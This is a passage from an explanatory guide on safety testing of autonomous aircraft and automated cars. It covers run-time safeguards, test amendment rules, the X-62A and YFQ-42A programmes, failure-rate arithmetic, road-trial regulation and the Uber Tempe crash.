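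The backup was a level 180-degree turn, in whichever direction was shorter. The team set an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a boundary on the map and load limits of 0.2 and 4 g. Over five flights, the system completed all 14 test points. It kept the jet inside the boundary and the altitude limits, even when the pilot repeatedly tried to exceed several limits in a ten-minute run.

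The load on the aircraft exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. Guardrails limited the commanded load on the assumption that the aircraft would follow smoothly, but the real aircraft overshot a little. A team could allow for this by setting the command limit slightly inside the true one. The jet also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and the system began to intervene higher above the floor than necessary. In some tests the jet rapidly lost speed, which Guardrails did not control.

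Fourteen successes are encouraging, but they don't rule out a fairly high failure rate. If the test points had been independent and equally difficult, a system that failed almost one time in five would still have had a 5% chance of passing all 14. Singletary also runs a company that develops this kind of safeguard, so a repeat of the tests by an independent team would be valuable.

A hostile human pilot is a good test of whether the system can withstand sustained pressure, but a weaker test of whether it can handle a neural network, which might reverse its commands many times a second. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes an earlier simulation in which a neural network flew a model of the X-62A under a related safeguard. But the network had only been trained to hold a given height, heading and speed, so its commands probably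 did not test the safeguard very hard.

AI agents have since flown more demanding tests. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight X-62A flights. After three months of integration and ground testing, the agent used a real sensor to track a live T-38 jet. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the pilots on board never had to use the safety switch in the aircraft's earlier dogfight tests.

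That is good evidence about the agents, at least in the conditions they met, but it is little evidence of how well the switch works, because nobody used it. A team that wants to rely on a takeover needs to practise takeovers, including some the pilot does not expect.

### How the safeguards fail

A monitor enforces whatever boundary is loaded, even if it is wrong. A one-minute error in an entered latitude moves the line by 1,852 metres, more than the entire 1,620-metre margin in the earlier example. A plausibility check would probably accept the entry, because the wrong line is still near the range. Drawing the loaded boundary over the range's chart makes the error much easier to see.

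Boundaries can also change in flight as parts of a range open and close. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues assume that the safety pilot will be flying the aircraft during these changes. This is sensible, since the new boundary might appear behind the aircraft or too close for it to turn away in time.

Nuisance trips can be just as harmful. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. To find out when a recovery counts as a nuisance, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, engineers decided that Auto GCAS should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before it would be too late to clear the ground, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then.

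A test team can accept earlier interventions than a combat pilot can, because it is flying partly to find out what the software does. But if the monitor intervenes so early that the aircraft never gets near the conditions the team wants to test, the team will want to loosen the limits. It should do that on the ground, after redoing the calculation behind them, and not between test points out of frustration with repeated interventions.

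The backup manoeuvre can endanger a chase aircraft, as the hypothetical jet's automatic left turn did. At 150 m/s and 60 degrees of bank, turning around takes the aircraft about 2,640 metres to one side. Guardrails does not yet avoid nearby aircraft, which Singletary and colleagues leave for future work. Until a system can avoid them, the team has to keep other aircraft out of the area the turn might cover.

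A backup turn also needs enough speed to avoid a stall. In a level turn at 60 degrees of bank, the wings have to produce twice their usual lift, which raises the stall speed by about 41%. An aircraft that stalls at 90 m/s in straight and level flight would stall at about 127 m/s in this turn. If the autonomy has let the speed fall to 120 m/s, the backup turn will stall the aircraft, so the monitor has to act before the aircraft gets that slow.

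Two monitors may require conflicting manoeuvres. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area at the same time. If separate systems deal with the more urgent danger first, the aircraft may clear the ground and then cross the boundary. A combined system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. If the team has only separate systems, it can raise the minimum altitude near the boundary so that the two dangers don't coincide.

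Sometimes the backup should be kept from acting. Auto GCAS, for example, does not start a recovery during refuelling from another aircraft, when a sudden pull-up could cause a collision. Engineers call such a block an interlock. If the interlock fails and stays on after refuelling, the aircraft is left unprotected.

### Testing the safeguards first

The team should test each safeguard before flying a test that depends on it. The Have Leash plan, for example, would test collision avoidance, then the boundary, then both together, and only then assess how well the neural network flies in formation. Some of the safeguard tests would use a scripted controller, which can fly towards a limit the same way each time.

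The table gives one possible programme for a new uncrewed aircraft.

| Safeguard | On the ground | In the air | Do not rely on it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command limits | Send commands that are too large, or that are dangerous together | Repeat a few at a safe height and moderate speed | The aircraft's response passes the limit |
| Automatic cut-off | Feed it speeds and heights just inside and outside its bounds | Set a temporary bound with plenty of room beyond it | It acts late or leaves nobody in control |
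| Boundary monitor | Freeze the position data, load a wrong boundary and remove the signal | Fly a scripted approach to an imaginary boundary in the middle of the range | The aircraft turns later or wider than predicted |
| Backup manoeuvre | Simulate it from the worst allowed speeds, banks and winds | Start it by hand, high up and away from other aircraft | It loses more height or speed than predicted |
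| Human takeover | Surprise the remote pilots in a simulator with a realistic link delay | Time takeovers from level flight, then from turns | The slowest takeover uses up the margin |
| Abort calls | Rehearse them with the whole crew and a failed radio | Make one practice call early in the flight | Anyone is unsure who has control |

Many ground tests deliberately give the system false information. The Department of Defense recommends a test interface through which testers can alter sensor readings, insert software faults and override the controls. The team needs to make sure nobody can use this interface by accident in flight, when a false position could send the aircraft towards the boundary.

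A team can also fly a safeguard without connecting it to the controls. In the wingman project that Montes analysed, the aircraft carried an automatic system for avoiding other aircraft that only recorded when it would have acted. The safety pilot was responsible for avoiding a collision. Such a recording can reveal nuisance trips at little risk, but it can't show whether the aircraft would have flown the manoeuvre correctly, so the team has to test that separately.

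If a safeguard works in each of 59 independent trials, the team can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than 5% of the time in those conditions. Few teams could make 59 flights for this, but a simulator could run that many approaches in an afternoon. The team can then use its flights to check whether the simulator's delays and turns match the aircraft's.

Planning for takeovers should start from the slowest time measured, not the average. If five surprise trials take four, five, five, six and nine seconds, the average is 5.8 seconds, and a margin based on it would have been too short for two of the five. Even nine seconds may be too short for a tired pilot near the end of a long flight.

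## What to do after a software change, an unexpected event or a crash

A team measures a remote pilot's takeover time with one version of the software and one display. If either changes later, the team has to work out which of its results still hold and whether it still has permission to fly.

### Which changes reopen the hazard analysis

The size of a software change is a poor guide to its effect on safety. Changing one line to double the maximum roll rate may create a new hazard, while rewriting 10,000 lines of the code that labels flight recordings probably won't, as long as the new code can't slow the computer that flies the aircraft.

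The control diagram from STPA is a better guide. If a change alters a command, the feedback that command depends on, the timing of either, or who is in charge, the team should revisit the parts of the analysis that relied on the old arrangement. The table applies this to the hypothetical uncrewed jet.

| Change | What the team should redo |
|---|---|
| A clearer label for the autonomy mode on the remote pilot's display | The entries that depend on the pilot knowing the mode, and a short simulator trial |
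| A retrained agent with the same inputs, outputs and limits | Simulations and the early, gentle flight tests; any probability grade based on the old agent's behaviour |
| A new input, such as the chase aircraft's position | The control diagram and every command that uses the input |
| A new monitor, command limit or backup manoeuvre | The analysis of that safeguard, then its ground and flight tests |
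| A chase aircraft on the other side | The analysis of every automatic turn, even though no software has changed |

A retrained agent needs less new analysis if the analysts treated the old one as a black box, as Bowers and Thomas's team did. Their list of unsafe control actions did not depend on how the agent was trained, but test results do. If the old agent never set off the automatic cut-off in 20 flights, those flights are only weak evidence about the new one.

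Even a change that improves safety can require further hazard analysis. Once the software is changed to turn the jet away from the chase aircraft instead of always turning left, it depends on a position report that it did not need before. If the report stops updating while the chase aircraft crosses from left to right, the jet may turn towards the chase aircraft.

### How Edwards amends an approved test

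Demsher describes several kinds of change to an approved test package, and the label determines who has to approve the change.

| Kind of change | Typical reason | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Major amendment | A new hazard, a new type of test, a different risk level, or a substantial change to the test's objectives or methods | The official for the highest risk level affected |
| Minor amendment | A change within the scope of the approved safety plan | Squadron commander |
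| Administrative change | A clarification that does not affect the safety plan or how the team conducts the test | Test safety officer |
| Review amendment | A check of the whole safety plan, at least every three years | The official for the whole package, or a more senior one |

Whether a change is major or minor matters most for high-risk tests, where a major change goes to the wing commander for approval but a squadron commander can approve a minor one. A team in a hurry therefore has a reason to call its change minor. The wing limits this temptation by leaving the decision about the safety plan to the chair of the review board or the wing's test safety office.

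A major amendment to the safety plan also needs a new independent review, if possible by the people who reviewed the original. If the amendment changes the risk level, the official for the higher of the two levels approves it, so the team can't avoid the more senior commander by lowering the rating.

The approving official can agree in advance to minor changes in the safety plan. An independent safety officer then only has to confirm that each change is minor and does not affect the risk level. After a major amendment, the team should ask the official to renew this agreement, because it may rest on assumptions that no longer hold.

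Demsher does not list a new software version by itself as a reason for an amendment. A revised supporting document, such as a new flight release or set of operating limits, does not require an amendment if it identifies no new hazard and does not change the accepted risk. This rule avoids pointless paperwork, but it is weak protection when the revised document accompanies new autonomy software, since the document may mention no new hazard because nobody has looked for one.

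The rule applies unless the package specifies otherwise, so the team can easily override it by requiring in the package that an independent safety officer assess every new version of the autonomy software before it flies.

### When a test goes differently from the plan

An unexpected test event is one that affects whether the team can continue safely. Demsher's examples include unexpected damage, an exceeded safety limit, results worse than predicted, a hazard that occurs more often than expected, and a safeguard that fails to prevent a hazard. A hazard that occurs for reasons the team does not fully understand also counts.

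The procedure at Edwards is strict about who can restart the test:

1. The team puts the test on hold, even if it only suspects such an event, and consults an independent safety officer.
2. If the officer confirms the event, the team notifies the review board, the safety office and the approving official, and records the event within one working day.
3. The related test points stay on hold. Unrelated ones can continue if the team and the safety officer agree.
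4. The team writes a major amendment that describes the event, its causes and the plan for resuming.
5. The approving official, or someone more senior, authorises the team to resume the suspended points.

The amendment can reasonably give the cause as a hypothesis, since the team may need another flight to find out what happened. But the safeguards for that flight should still work if the hypothesis is wrong. For example, if the team thinks a slow data link delayed the jet's turn, it should repeat the test with enough room for the jet to turn late again.

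After a mishap, the team must suspend testing immediately and notify the wing's safety office. The amendment does not replace any mishap investigation the Air Force requires.

Unexpected events are harder to recognise with learned software, because the team needs a prediction to compare the result with. A team that sees the jet turn 1.9 nautical miles from the boundary can easily decide that this is how the network normally behaves. If the team had predicted a turn between 2.0 and 2.2 miles, it would have to stop and explain the difference. The prediction can come from simulation and cover a wide range, but the team should write it down before the flight.

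If an indicated value crosses a limit only because the instrument was miscalibrated, Demsher does not count it as an unexpected test event. This exemption works for a sensor that only sends data to engineers. But if the autonomy software also uses the sensor, the wrong reading may have affected its commands, and the team should treat that reading as a possible hazard.

### New software within hours on the X-62A

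The X-62A programme shows how fast autonomy software can change. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software changes across 21 test flights. The flights took place between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024). That is an average of nearly 4,800 changed lines per flight, with a flight about every two weeks.

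Flights were sometimes closer together than these averages suggest. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, although they served two research programmes and may not all be among the 21. Engineers could switch between the two programmes' algorithms in minutes. They could also update an agent using data from a flight and fly the new version within hours.

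The number of changed lines also doesn't show how often the aircraft's behaviour changed. Developers can change how an aircraft flies without editing any code by retraining its neural network, because what the network has learned is stored as numbers. The total combines all flight-critical changes, so it doesn't separate changes to the agents from changes to the software around them.

Reviewers ideally receive the package 33 days before a test, so the process could not start again for every one of these updates. An official quoted by the laboratory said the team could fly new agents so quickly without airworthiness or safety problems because of the design of the X-62A's safety trip system, which takes control away from the agent. The approval presumably covered any agent that flew within fixed protections. This is a sensible way to approve software that changes daily, as long as the protections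 stay the same. If an update also changes the safety trip, the team can no longer rely on its earlier tests of that system.

The protections must also cover the most demanding thing a new agent might do. Kohler reports that in the dogfights the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, aircraft on a collision course would have collided in 1.1 seconds. An onboard safety pilot could not be expected to notice and correct a new agent's mistake in that time, so any protection would have had to act earlier.

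The team built up to these passes by starting with defensive manoeuvres. Repeating the whole build-up after a software update would take too long, but the crew could begin the next flight with a short, fixed set of gentle manoeuvres. If the new agent flew them differently from how it had in the simulator, the crew could stop before the first close pass.

### The crash of the YFQ-42A

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off from an airport in California owned by its manufacturer, General Atomics. The YFQ-42A is one of the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, semi-autonomous jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. It is uncrewed, so it has no safety pilot to take the controls. Defense One's *General Atomics pauses drone wingman flight tests after crash* (2026) reported that nobody was hurt and that the company had stopped all flight tests of the type.

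The Air Force and General Atomics investigated the crash together. According to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing*, the cause was an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". The company changed the software, and what it calls technical authorities endorsed the changes after an evaluation. Flights resumed on 20 May, 44 days after the crash, according to Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* (2026). Ground testing continued in the meantime.

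An autopilot needs the aircraft's weight because a heavier aircraft has to fly faster to stay up. In a hypothetical case, a jet weighs 5,000 kg and stalls at 120 knots, but its autopilot calculates a weight of 4,000 kg. Stall speed varies with the square root of weight, so the autopilot calculates a stall speed of about 107 knots. If the jet lifts off 10% above that, at 118 knots, it is below its real stall speed.

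The centre of gravity, the point where the aircraft would balance, affects how strongly the aircraft responds to the controls. If it is further back than the position the autopilot uses, the same control movement raises the nose more than intended, and the aircraft has less tendency to settle again. The company did not state in its announcement how large the real error was, in which direction it lay, or whether the autopilot had the wrong data or miscalculated from the right data.

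The failure was in the flight autonomy, not the mission autonomy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*. Collins Aerospace and Shield AI are developing the programme's separate mission software. The YFQ-42A had flown with Collins's version by February, according to the magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*.

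Mission software depends on the flight software underneath it. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* describes how, in October 2026, an F-22 pilot gave broad orders to a YFQ-44A, the rival aircraft built by Anduril, and its software determined how to carry them out. Even when such software works well, the aircraft can still crash if the autopilot has the wrong weight for it.

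Safeguards can also be new and unproven. Test plans for new autonomy often use the autopilot as the backup, on the assumption that it is proven. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* traces the fault in the YFQ-42A mishap to a newly designed, high-performance autopilot developed for that aircraft. A monitor that handed control to an autopilot with this fault might have made things worse.

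In STPA terms, this would be a controller with a wrong process model, as in the Mars lander's early engine shutdown. STPA was not necessarily needed to find it, because pilots have checked weight and balance before flight for generations and a conventional analysis could easily include an error in either. The fault may also have been subtle, for instance if the calculation was wrong only for a particular fuel load.

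Neither the Air Force nor General Atomics appears to have published a full accident report by early December 2026, though the programme has continued. In *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*, Scanlon (2026) reported the first production contracts on 18 June, 29 days after the YFQ-42A returned to flight. In *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, Stassis (2026) reported on 1 December that the aircraft had fired a missile from its internal bay at a digital target.

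### "Failing forward" or "fly-fix-fly"

Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's purchases of fighters and advanced aircraft, defended the programme after the crash by saying that it was set up to learn, even from "failing forward", according to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*. He argued that the response to the crash "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", which would get the aircraft into service sooner.

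There are good reasons to accept the loss of a prototype in testing, and a programme that never loses one may be spending too much time and money on avoiding losses. In this crash, the aircraft had no crew, nobody on the ground was hurt, and the company corrected the fault before the Air Force ordered production. The Air Force also had a second type to fly, the YFQ-44A, and its Experimental Operations Unit flew several sorties with it in the week of the crash. If the fault had first appeared in combat, a pilot relying on the aircraft might have died.

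To an outside observer, however, "failing forward" looks the same as the "fly-fix-fly" approach that the Department of Defense's own guidebook criticises. In both, an aircraft crashes, engineers find the cause and change the software, and another aircraft flies. They differ in what people knew and decided before the crash, so a good response afterwards can't show that the risk was justified.

Helfrich also said that the team had "pushed the envelope", which normally means flying faster, higher or with a heavier load than before. A crash just after take-off could fit this description if the take-off itself was the new condition, but fits much less well if it was a routine take-off on the way to a test.

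The records from before the flight should settle most of this.

| Record | Suggests a deliberate risk | Suggests a missed hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard worksheets | They list a wrong weight or centre of gravity as a cause, with safeguards | They omit it or treat the autopilot's figures as certain |
| Purpose of the take-off | To try a new weight, loading or autopilot version | To reach the test area in a condition the team thought it had cleared |
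| Ground tests | The team fed the autopilot wrong values, and the remaining questions needed a flight | Nobody compared the autopilot's figures with those of the weighed aircraft |
| Data from earlier flights | The figures were right, or the team had investigated the differences | The same error was there and nobody noticed |
| Risk acceptance | An official accepted the possible loss of the aircraft from this cause | An official accepted only the general risk of flying a new aircraft |

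Taking a risk deliberately also means comparing it with the cost of finding out another way. Suppose a ground check would cost $100,000, including the delay, and would remove a 1% chance of losing a $6 million jet. The expected saving is $60,000, so a team could reasonably skip the check if a crash would endanger nobody. At 5%, the expected saving would be $300,000 and skipping the check would be a mistake. The six-week pause after a crash strengthens the case for the check. Nobody can estimate the chance precisely, but a team that chose the risk should be able to show the estimate it used.

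Both descriptions could be partly true. The Air Force may have knowingly accepted a higher chance of losing prototypes, while the engineers missed this particular way of losing one. This seems to me the most likely explanation, though there is little public evidence. If so, the strategy may still be sound, but the crash doesn't show it working as planned, and the programme should investigate why its analysis missed the error as well as how to correct it.

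The answer affects how far the correction should go. If the only problem was one faulty formula, correcting it and testing the result may be enough. If nobody asked where the autopilot gets its figures, the sources for fuel, wind or landing gear position may also have gone unchecked. The team should also find everything else that uses the calculated weight, including the command limits and the simulator.

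### Building an argument that can change with the aircraft

As tests succeed, the team will want permission to fly faster, closer to other aircraft or with fewer safeguards. An assurance case is one way to decide whether the results justify this. It is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. The Department of Defense recommends assurance cases for autonomous systems.

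The main claim for the hypothetical jet might be that it will stay inside the test range when it flies towards the boundary at up to 300 knots. The argument divides this claim into smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence | What would invalidate the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The jet knows where it is | Comparison with range radar on ten flights | A new navigation sensor or receiver |
| The monitor acts in time | Delays measured in ground tests | Software that slows the shared computer |
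| The backup turn fits in the remaining space | Measured turns at 300 knots and 45 degrees of bank | A higher speed or a gentler turn |
| The remote pilot can take over if the monitor fails | The slowest takeover in surprise simulator trials | A new display, a slower link or an untrained pilot |

If the team wants to fly at 350 knots, it can use the table to see what it has to redo. The turn radius grows from about 1.3 to 1.8 nautical miles, so the third claim needs new tests and the monitor has to act earlier. The pilot will also have less time to take over at a given distance. The comparison with range radar probably still holds. After a software update, the team can go through the last column in the same way to decide which tests to repeat, which is much quicker than repeating them all.

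People usually write assurance cases to get approval, and they can find a document to support almost any claim. A case with a report attached to every claim may look complete even if the most important claim is missing. Hazard analysis is a good remedy because each loss scenario is a reason why a claim might be false. Someone who did not write the case should use those scenarios to challenge it. For the jet, this reviewer might point out that staying inside the range does not guarantee avoiding the chase aircraft.

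### Approving one task at a time

Task-based certification, which the Department of Defense also recommends, limits an approval to a particular job. Aviation authorities already do this with pilots. They might let a new pilot fly a small aircraft in good weather, but require further tests before the pilot flies in cloud or carries passengers in an airliner. Similarly, an authority could approve autonomy software to fly a holding pattern long before approving it to join a formation.

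Researchers at the University of Maryland have studied one such task, in which a rotorcraft chooses its own landing site. It is a good example because helicopter pilots do it routinely, which provides a human standard for comparison, and because a wrong choice can destroy the aircraft. The task is also narrow enough for people to agree on what a good choice is.

In a hypothetical example, the authority might first approve the software only for daylight, light winds and dry ground. Experienced pilots would judge which landing sites were acceptable, based on slope, surface and obstacles. The team would then show the software many sites and count how often it accepted a bad one, which could cause a crash, and how often it rejected a good one. Rejecting a good site is usually harmless, but if the software rejects too many, the aircraft could run out of fuel while searching.

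If the software is tested on 300 unsuitable sites and rejects them all, the team can be 95% confident that it would accept fewer than about 1% of unsuitable sites, provided the test sites are independent and typical of those it will encounter. If one site in ten is unsuitable, this means at most about one bad acceptance per 1,000 sites. Testing on 300 snow-free pictures of the same valley would support a much weaker conclusion and would not show how the software performs in snow.

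The authority could widen the approval in steps. At first the software might only recommend a site while a pilot makes the choice. Later it might choose with the pilot able to refuse, and eventually choose alone. Each disagreement between pilot and software would be useful evidence, especially if someone later inspected the site to see which choice was better.

Approving tasks separately does not cover the transitions between them. Software that chooses landing sites well and flies approaches well could still choose a site that the aircraft lacks the fuel to reach. The hazard analysis should therefore cover the whole flight, including these transitions.

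### What clean flight hours can prove

It is tempting to widen an approval because nothing has gone wrong. The arithmetic shows how little this can justify. If a failure occurs at a constant average rate of *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is:

P(no failures) = e^(−rn)

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5%. Then rn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the upper limit with 95% confidence is:

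r ≈ 3/n

After 50 hours without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/50, or 0.06 per hour. An aircraft that failed on average once every 17 hours would still have about a 5% chance of flying those 50 hours without a failure. The true rate may be far lower, but these hours alone are not enough to show it. The limit is 60 times the lowest rate the Air Force classes as "frequent" for a hazard.

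The next table shows how many clean hours a team would need to rule out each of the Air Force's probability grades, and how long that would take a small fleet flying 50 hours a week.

| To show that the rate is below | Grade ruled out | Clean hours needed | Time at 50 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | Frequent | 3,000 | 14 months |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | Probable | 30,000 | 11.5 years |
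| 1 in 100,000 hours | Occasional | 300,000 | 115 years |

A crash raises the upper limit on the failure rate, to about 0.095 per hour for one failure in 50 hours. After a fix, engineers can fairly exclude that failure if they understand the cause and have shown that the fix works, but the corrected software then starts with zero failure-free hours. If the YFQ-42A fleet had flown two hours every day between its return to flight and the production contract, it would have accumulated 58 failure-free hours, enough for an upper limit of about 0.05 per hour. Confidence in the fix therefore had to come mostly from understanding the fault and testing the correction on the ground.

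Frequent updates limit the flight hours a team can collect on one version of the software. A fleet that flies 50 hours a week and gets new autonomy software every Monday will never have more than 50 hours on one version. The team can combine hours from several versions only for failures that the updates could not have affected. New autonomy software normally doesn't affect the fuel pump, so earlier hours without a pump failure still count. But it may change how the aircraft turns at the boundary, in which case earlier hours without a late turn don't count.

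The formula also assumes that the hours are representative. Fifty hours in calm weather provide almost no evidence about turbulence, while 50 hours of deliberately difficult tests may provide more evidence than the formula suggests. Good engineering evidence can also justify a lower estimated failure rate. For example, there is no reason to assume that a well-understood generator fails every 17 hours just because it is new to this aircraft.

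A team could make up the missing hours in simulation, running 30,000 hours in a few days. If nothing went wrong, the team could put the failure rate in the simulator below 1 in 10,000 hours. The real rate could still be much higher if the simulator contains the same errors as the software. For example, if both take the aircraft's weight from the same wrong table, simulated take-offs won't reveal the error.

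## How the order differs for road vehicles

A test aircraft normally needs an authority's permission to fly, based on at least some evidence about the aircraft. A prototype automated car can often drive on public roads without comparable approval of its driving software. Its developer typically takes a production car that already meets national safety standards, adds sensors, computers and software, and puts an employee, called the safety driver, in the driver's seat to supervise. Much of the test's safety depends on the safety driver paying attention.

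The best-documented failure of this arrangement killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber had installed its system in a Volvo XC90 that met every applicable federal standard. It had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, which breached no standard because none required emergency braking.

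### Who gives permission, and on what evidence

California requires more evidence than most places. Under rules adopted on 28 April 2026, a developer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to put the vehicle into commercial service. The California Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the permits, gives the minimum as 50,000 test miles in each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Robotaxi companies must also meet separate requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

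Even for tests with a safety driver, California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* requires the developer to describe its safety case, which is an assurance case for the driving system. The description must cover the software, cybersecurity, operations and how the company manages safety. The developer must also have tested the vehicle in controlled conditions that resemble the intended roads as closely as practicable, and must show that it can pay $5 million in damages. The department then reviews the application, sometimes with help from outside experts, and can refuse it.

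This review combines parts of an airworthiness assessment and a test safety review, but the developer must still determine that the vehicle is safe enough to leave the test track. The application must include each vehicle's software version, but the department's examples of changes that need a revised application are mostly about drivers, vehicles and training. Although the examples are not exhaustive, a developer could easily conclude from them that weekly software updates need no further review.

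Meeting the mileage requirement is also weak evidence of safety. By the same arithmetic as for clean flight hours, 50,000 miles without a fatal crash rule out, with 95% confidence, only fatal crash rates above about one per 17,000 miles. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles. The requirement is more useful for making developers gain experience before they remove the driver.

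The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal standards for vehicles, while the states regulate drivers and road use. Automated driving software doesn't fit this division neatly, because it is part of the vehicle but does the driver's job. In 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that NHTSA had no safety standard for such software and no procedure for assessing it. NHTSA invited developers to submit safety self-assessments, but did not approve or publicly evaluate them. Only 16 developers had submitted one, although 62 held California testing permits. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require the assessments and evaluate them. Anyone planning a trial in late 2026 should check state rules and any newer federal ones.

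State rules still vary widely. The trade site Carrier Atlas describes California's rules as more prescriptive than those of at least 26 other states that have embraced testing. In Arizona in 2019, a company testing with a person in the vehicle did not have to submit anything.

In the United Kingdom, a company that uses a safety driver and an otherwise road-legal vehicle can largely decide when to start testing. The government's *Code of practice automated vehicle trialling* is guidance and leaves responsibility for safety with whoever organises the trial. More advanced trials may need exemptions or authorisations for the vehicle, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Vehicles Trialling*. On 24 June 2026, the government updated its guidance, *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019), partly to clarify the requirements for safety drivers.

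Testing without a safety driver falls under a separate British scheme. Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026) reports that the permit rules for passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026 and do not cover Northern Ireland. The first permits will last about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations*. Gardner (2026) explains in *Automated vehicles government launches self-driving pilot scheme* that a vehicle that still needs a person to monitor it cannot use this scheme. Such a vehicle stays under the trialling code.

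| Place | Test with a safety driver | Test without one |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2026 | DMV permit, after a review that includes the safety case | A separate DMV permit, after the required miles with a driver |
| Arizona, 2019 | No application or statement | A written statement that the vehicle meets basic requirements, which the state had no process for verifying |
| Great Britain, 2026 | The organiser's decision, guided by the code | The pilot scheme, with a permit for passenger services |

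### Preparing a road trial

Standards bodies have published guidance for developers whose government requires little of them. J3018, from the engineering society SAE International, covers road tests supervised by a person in the vehicle. According to NTSB, the 2015 edition covers the choice of routes, a gradual move to harder roads, driver training, and how the driver or the system should disengage the automation. It does not set performance criteria. The British specification PAS 1881, BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials*, covers the safety case for a trial with a safety driver on board.

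UL, an American safety testing and standards organisation, designed UL 4600 for evaluating finished automated vehicles, and the NTSB did not expect the draft standard to contain comprehensive guidance for road tests. A developer can use it to plan the evidence that the finished product will need, but the road trial needs its own safety argument. J3018 and UL 4600 have changed since 2019, so developers should use the current editions.

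Suppose a company wants to test an automated car on a six-mile loop through a city. Its preparation might go as follows.

The company decides where the car may drive by setting limits on roads, speed, weather and light. Uber's limits in Tempe excluded highways, heavy rain and speeds above 45 mph, but not darkness. Speed is a good limit to set first because it is easy to control. If the safety driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and the brakes then slow the car at 7 m/s², the car stops in about 26 metres from 25 mph and 59 metres from 45 mph. Pennsylvania's 2018 guidance asked for a second person in the front or enhanced driver training for tests above 25 mph.

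The hazard analysis should cover the whole trial. An STPA-style control diagram would include the software, the safety driver, the supervisors and any braking system that came with the car. The analysis also has to include road users who break the rules, such as pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks, because the company has no control over what they do.

The company should test the car on a closed track, where motorised dummies can step into the road between junctions, at night, pushing bicycles or emerging from behind parked vans. It should also test the takeover controls. The BSI specification covers evidence that drivers can rely on these controls, including in emergencies. The margin depends on the slowest surprise takeover, as it does for remote pilots. If that takeover takes 2.5 seconds at 25 mph, the car travels 28 metres before braking and another 9 metres while stopping. The driver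 must be able to recognise the danger at least 37 metres away, whether or not the software has recognised it.

The company also has to select, train and monitor its safety drivers. California requires drivers to have, among other things, a valid licence for the previous three years and no drink- or drug-driving conviction in the previous ten. Training must include the system's limitations and practice in recovering from dangerous situations. The company also needs to plan for boredom. People become worse at noticing a machine's failures when it rarely fails, so the driver's job gets harder as the software improves. Short shifts, a second person in the car and cameras that detect when the driver looks away help.

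The main claim of the safety case for this trial might be that the trial is acceptably safe on this loop, at up to 25 mph, with this software and a trained driver. Much of the evidence will be about the driver. A record showing that drivers watched the road during 98% of a month's driving would be useful, but the length of each lapse matters just as much. At 25 mph, a vehicle travels about 34 metres during a three-second lapse.

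The company should decide which conditions will stop testing. Some should end automated driving at once, such as a failed sensor or rain beyond the agreed limit. Others should end the shift, such as a driver repeatedly looking away. A few should stop every car in the fleet. If the software loses track of a pedestrian and the driver has to brake, the other cars probably have the same fault, so the company should suspend automated driving until it understands what happened. It needs to name someone who can make that decision at any hour, including weekends.

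### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Uber's test car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile loop, and the software had been driving for 19 minutes. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash from the car's data and its inward-facing camera.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the software did | What the safety driver did |
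|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 mph | | Looked down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", predicting that she was stationary or moving along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Still looking down |
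| 1.5 | 44 mph | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Still looking down |
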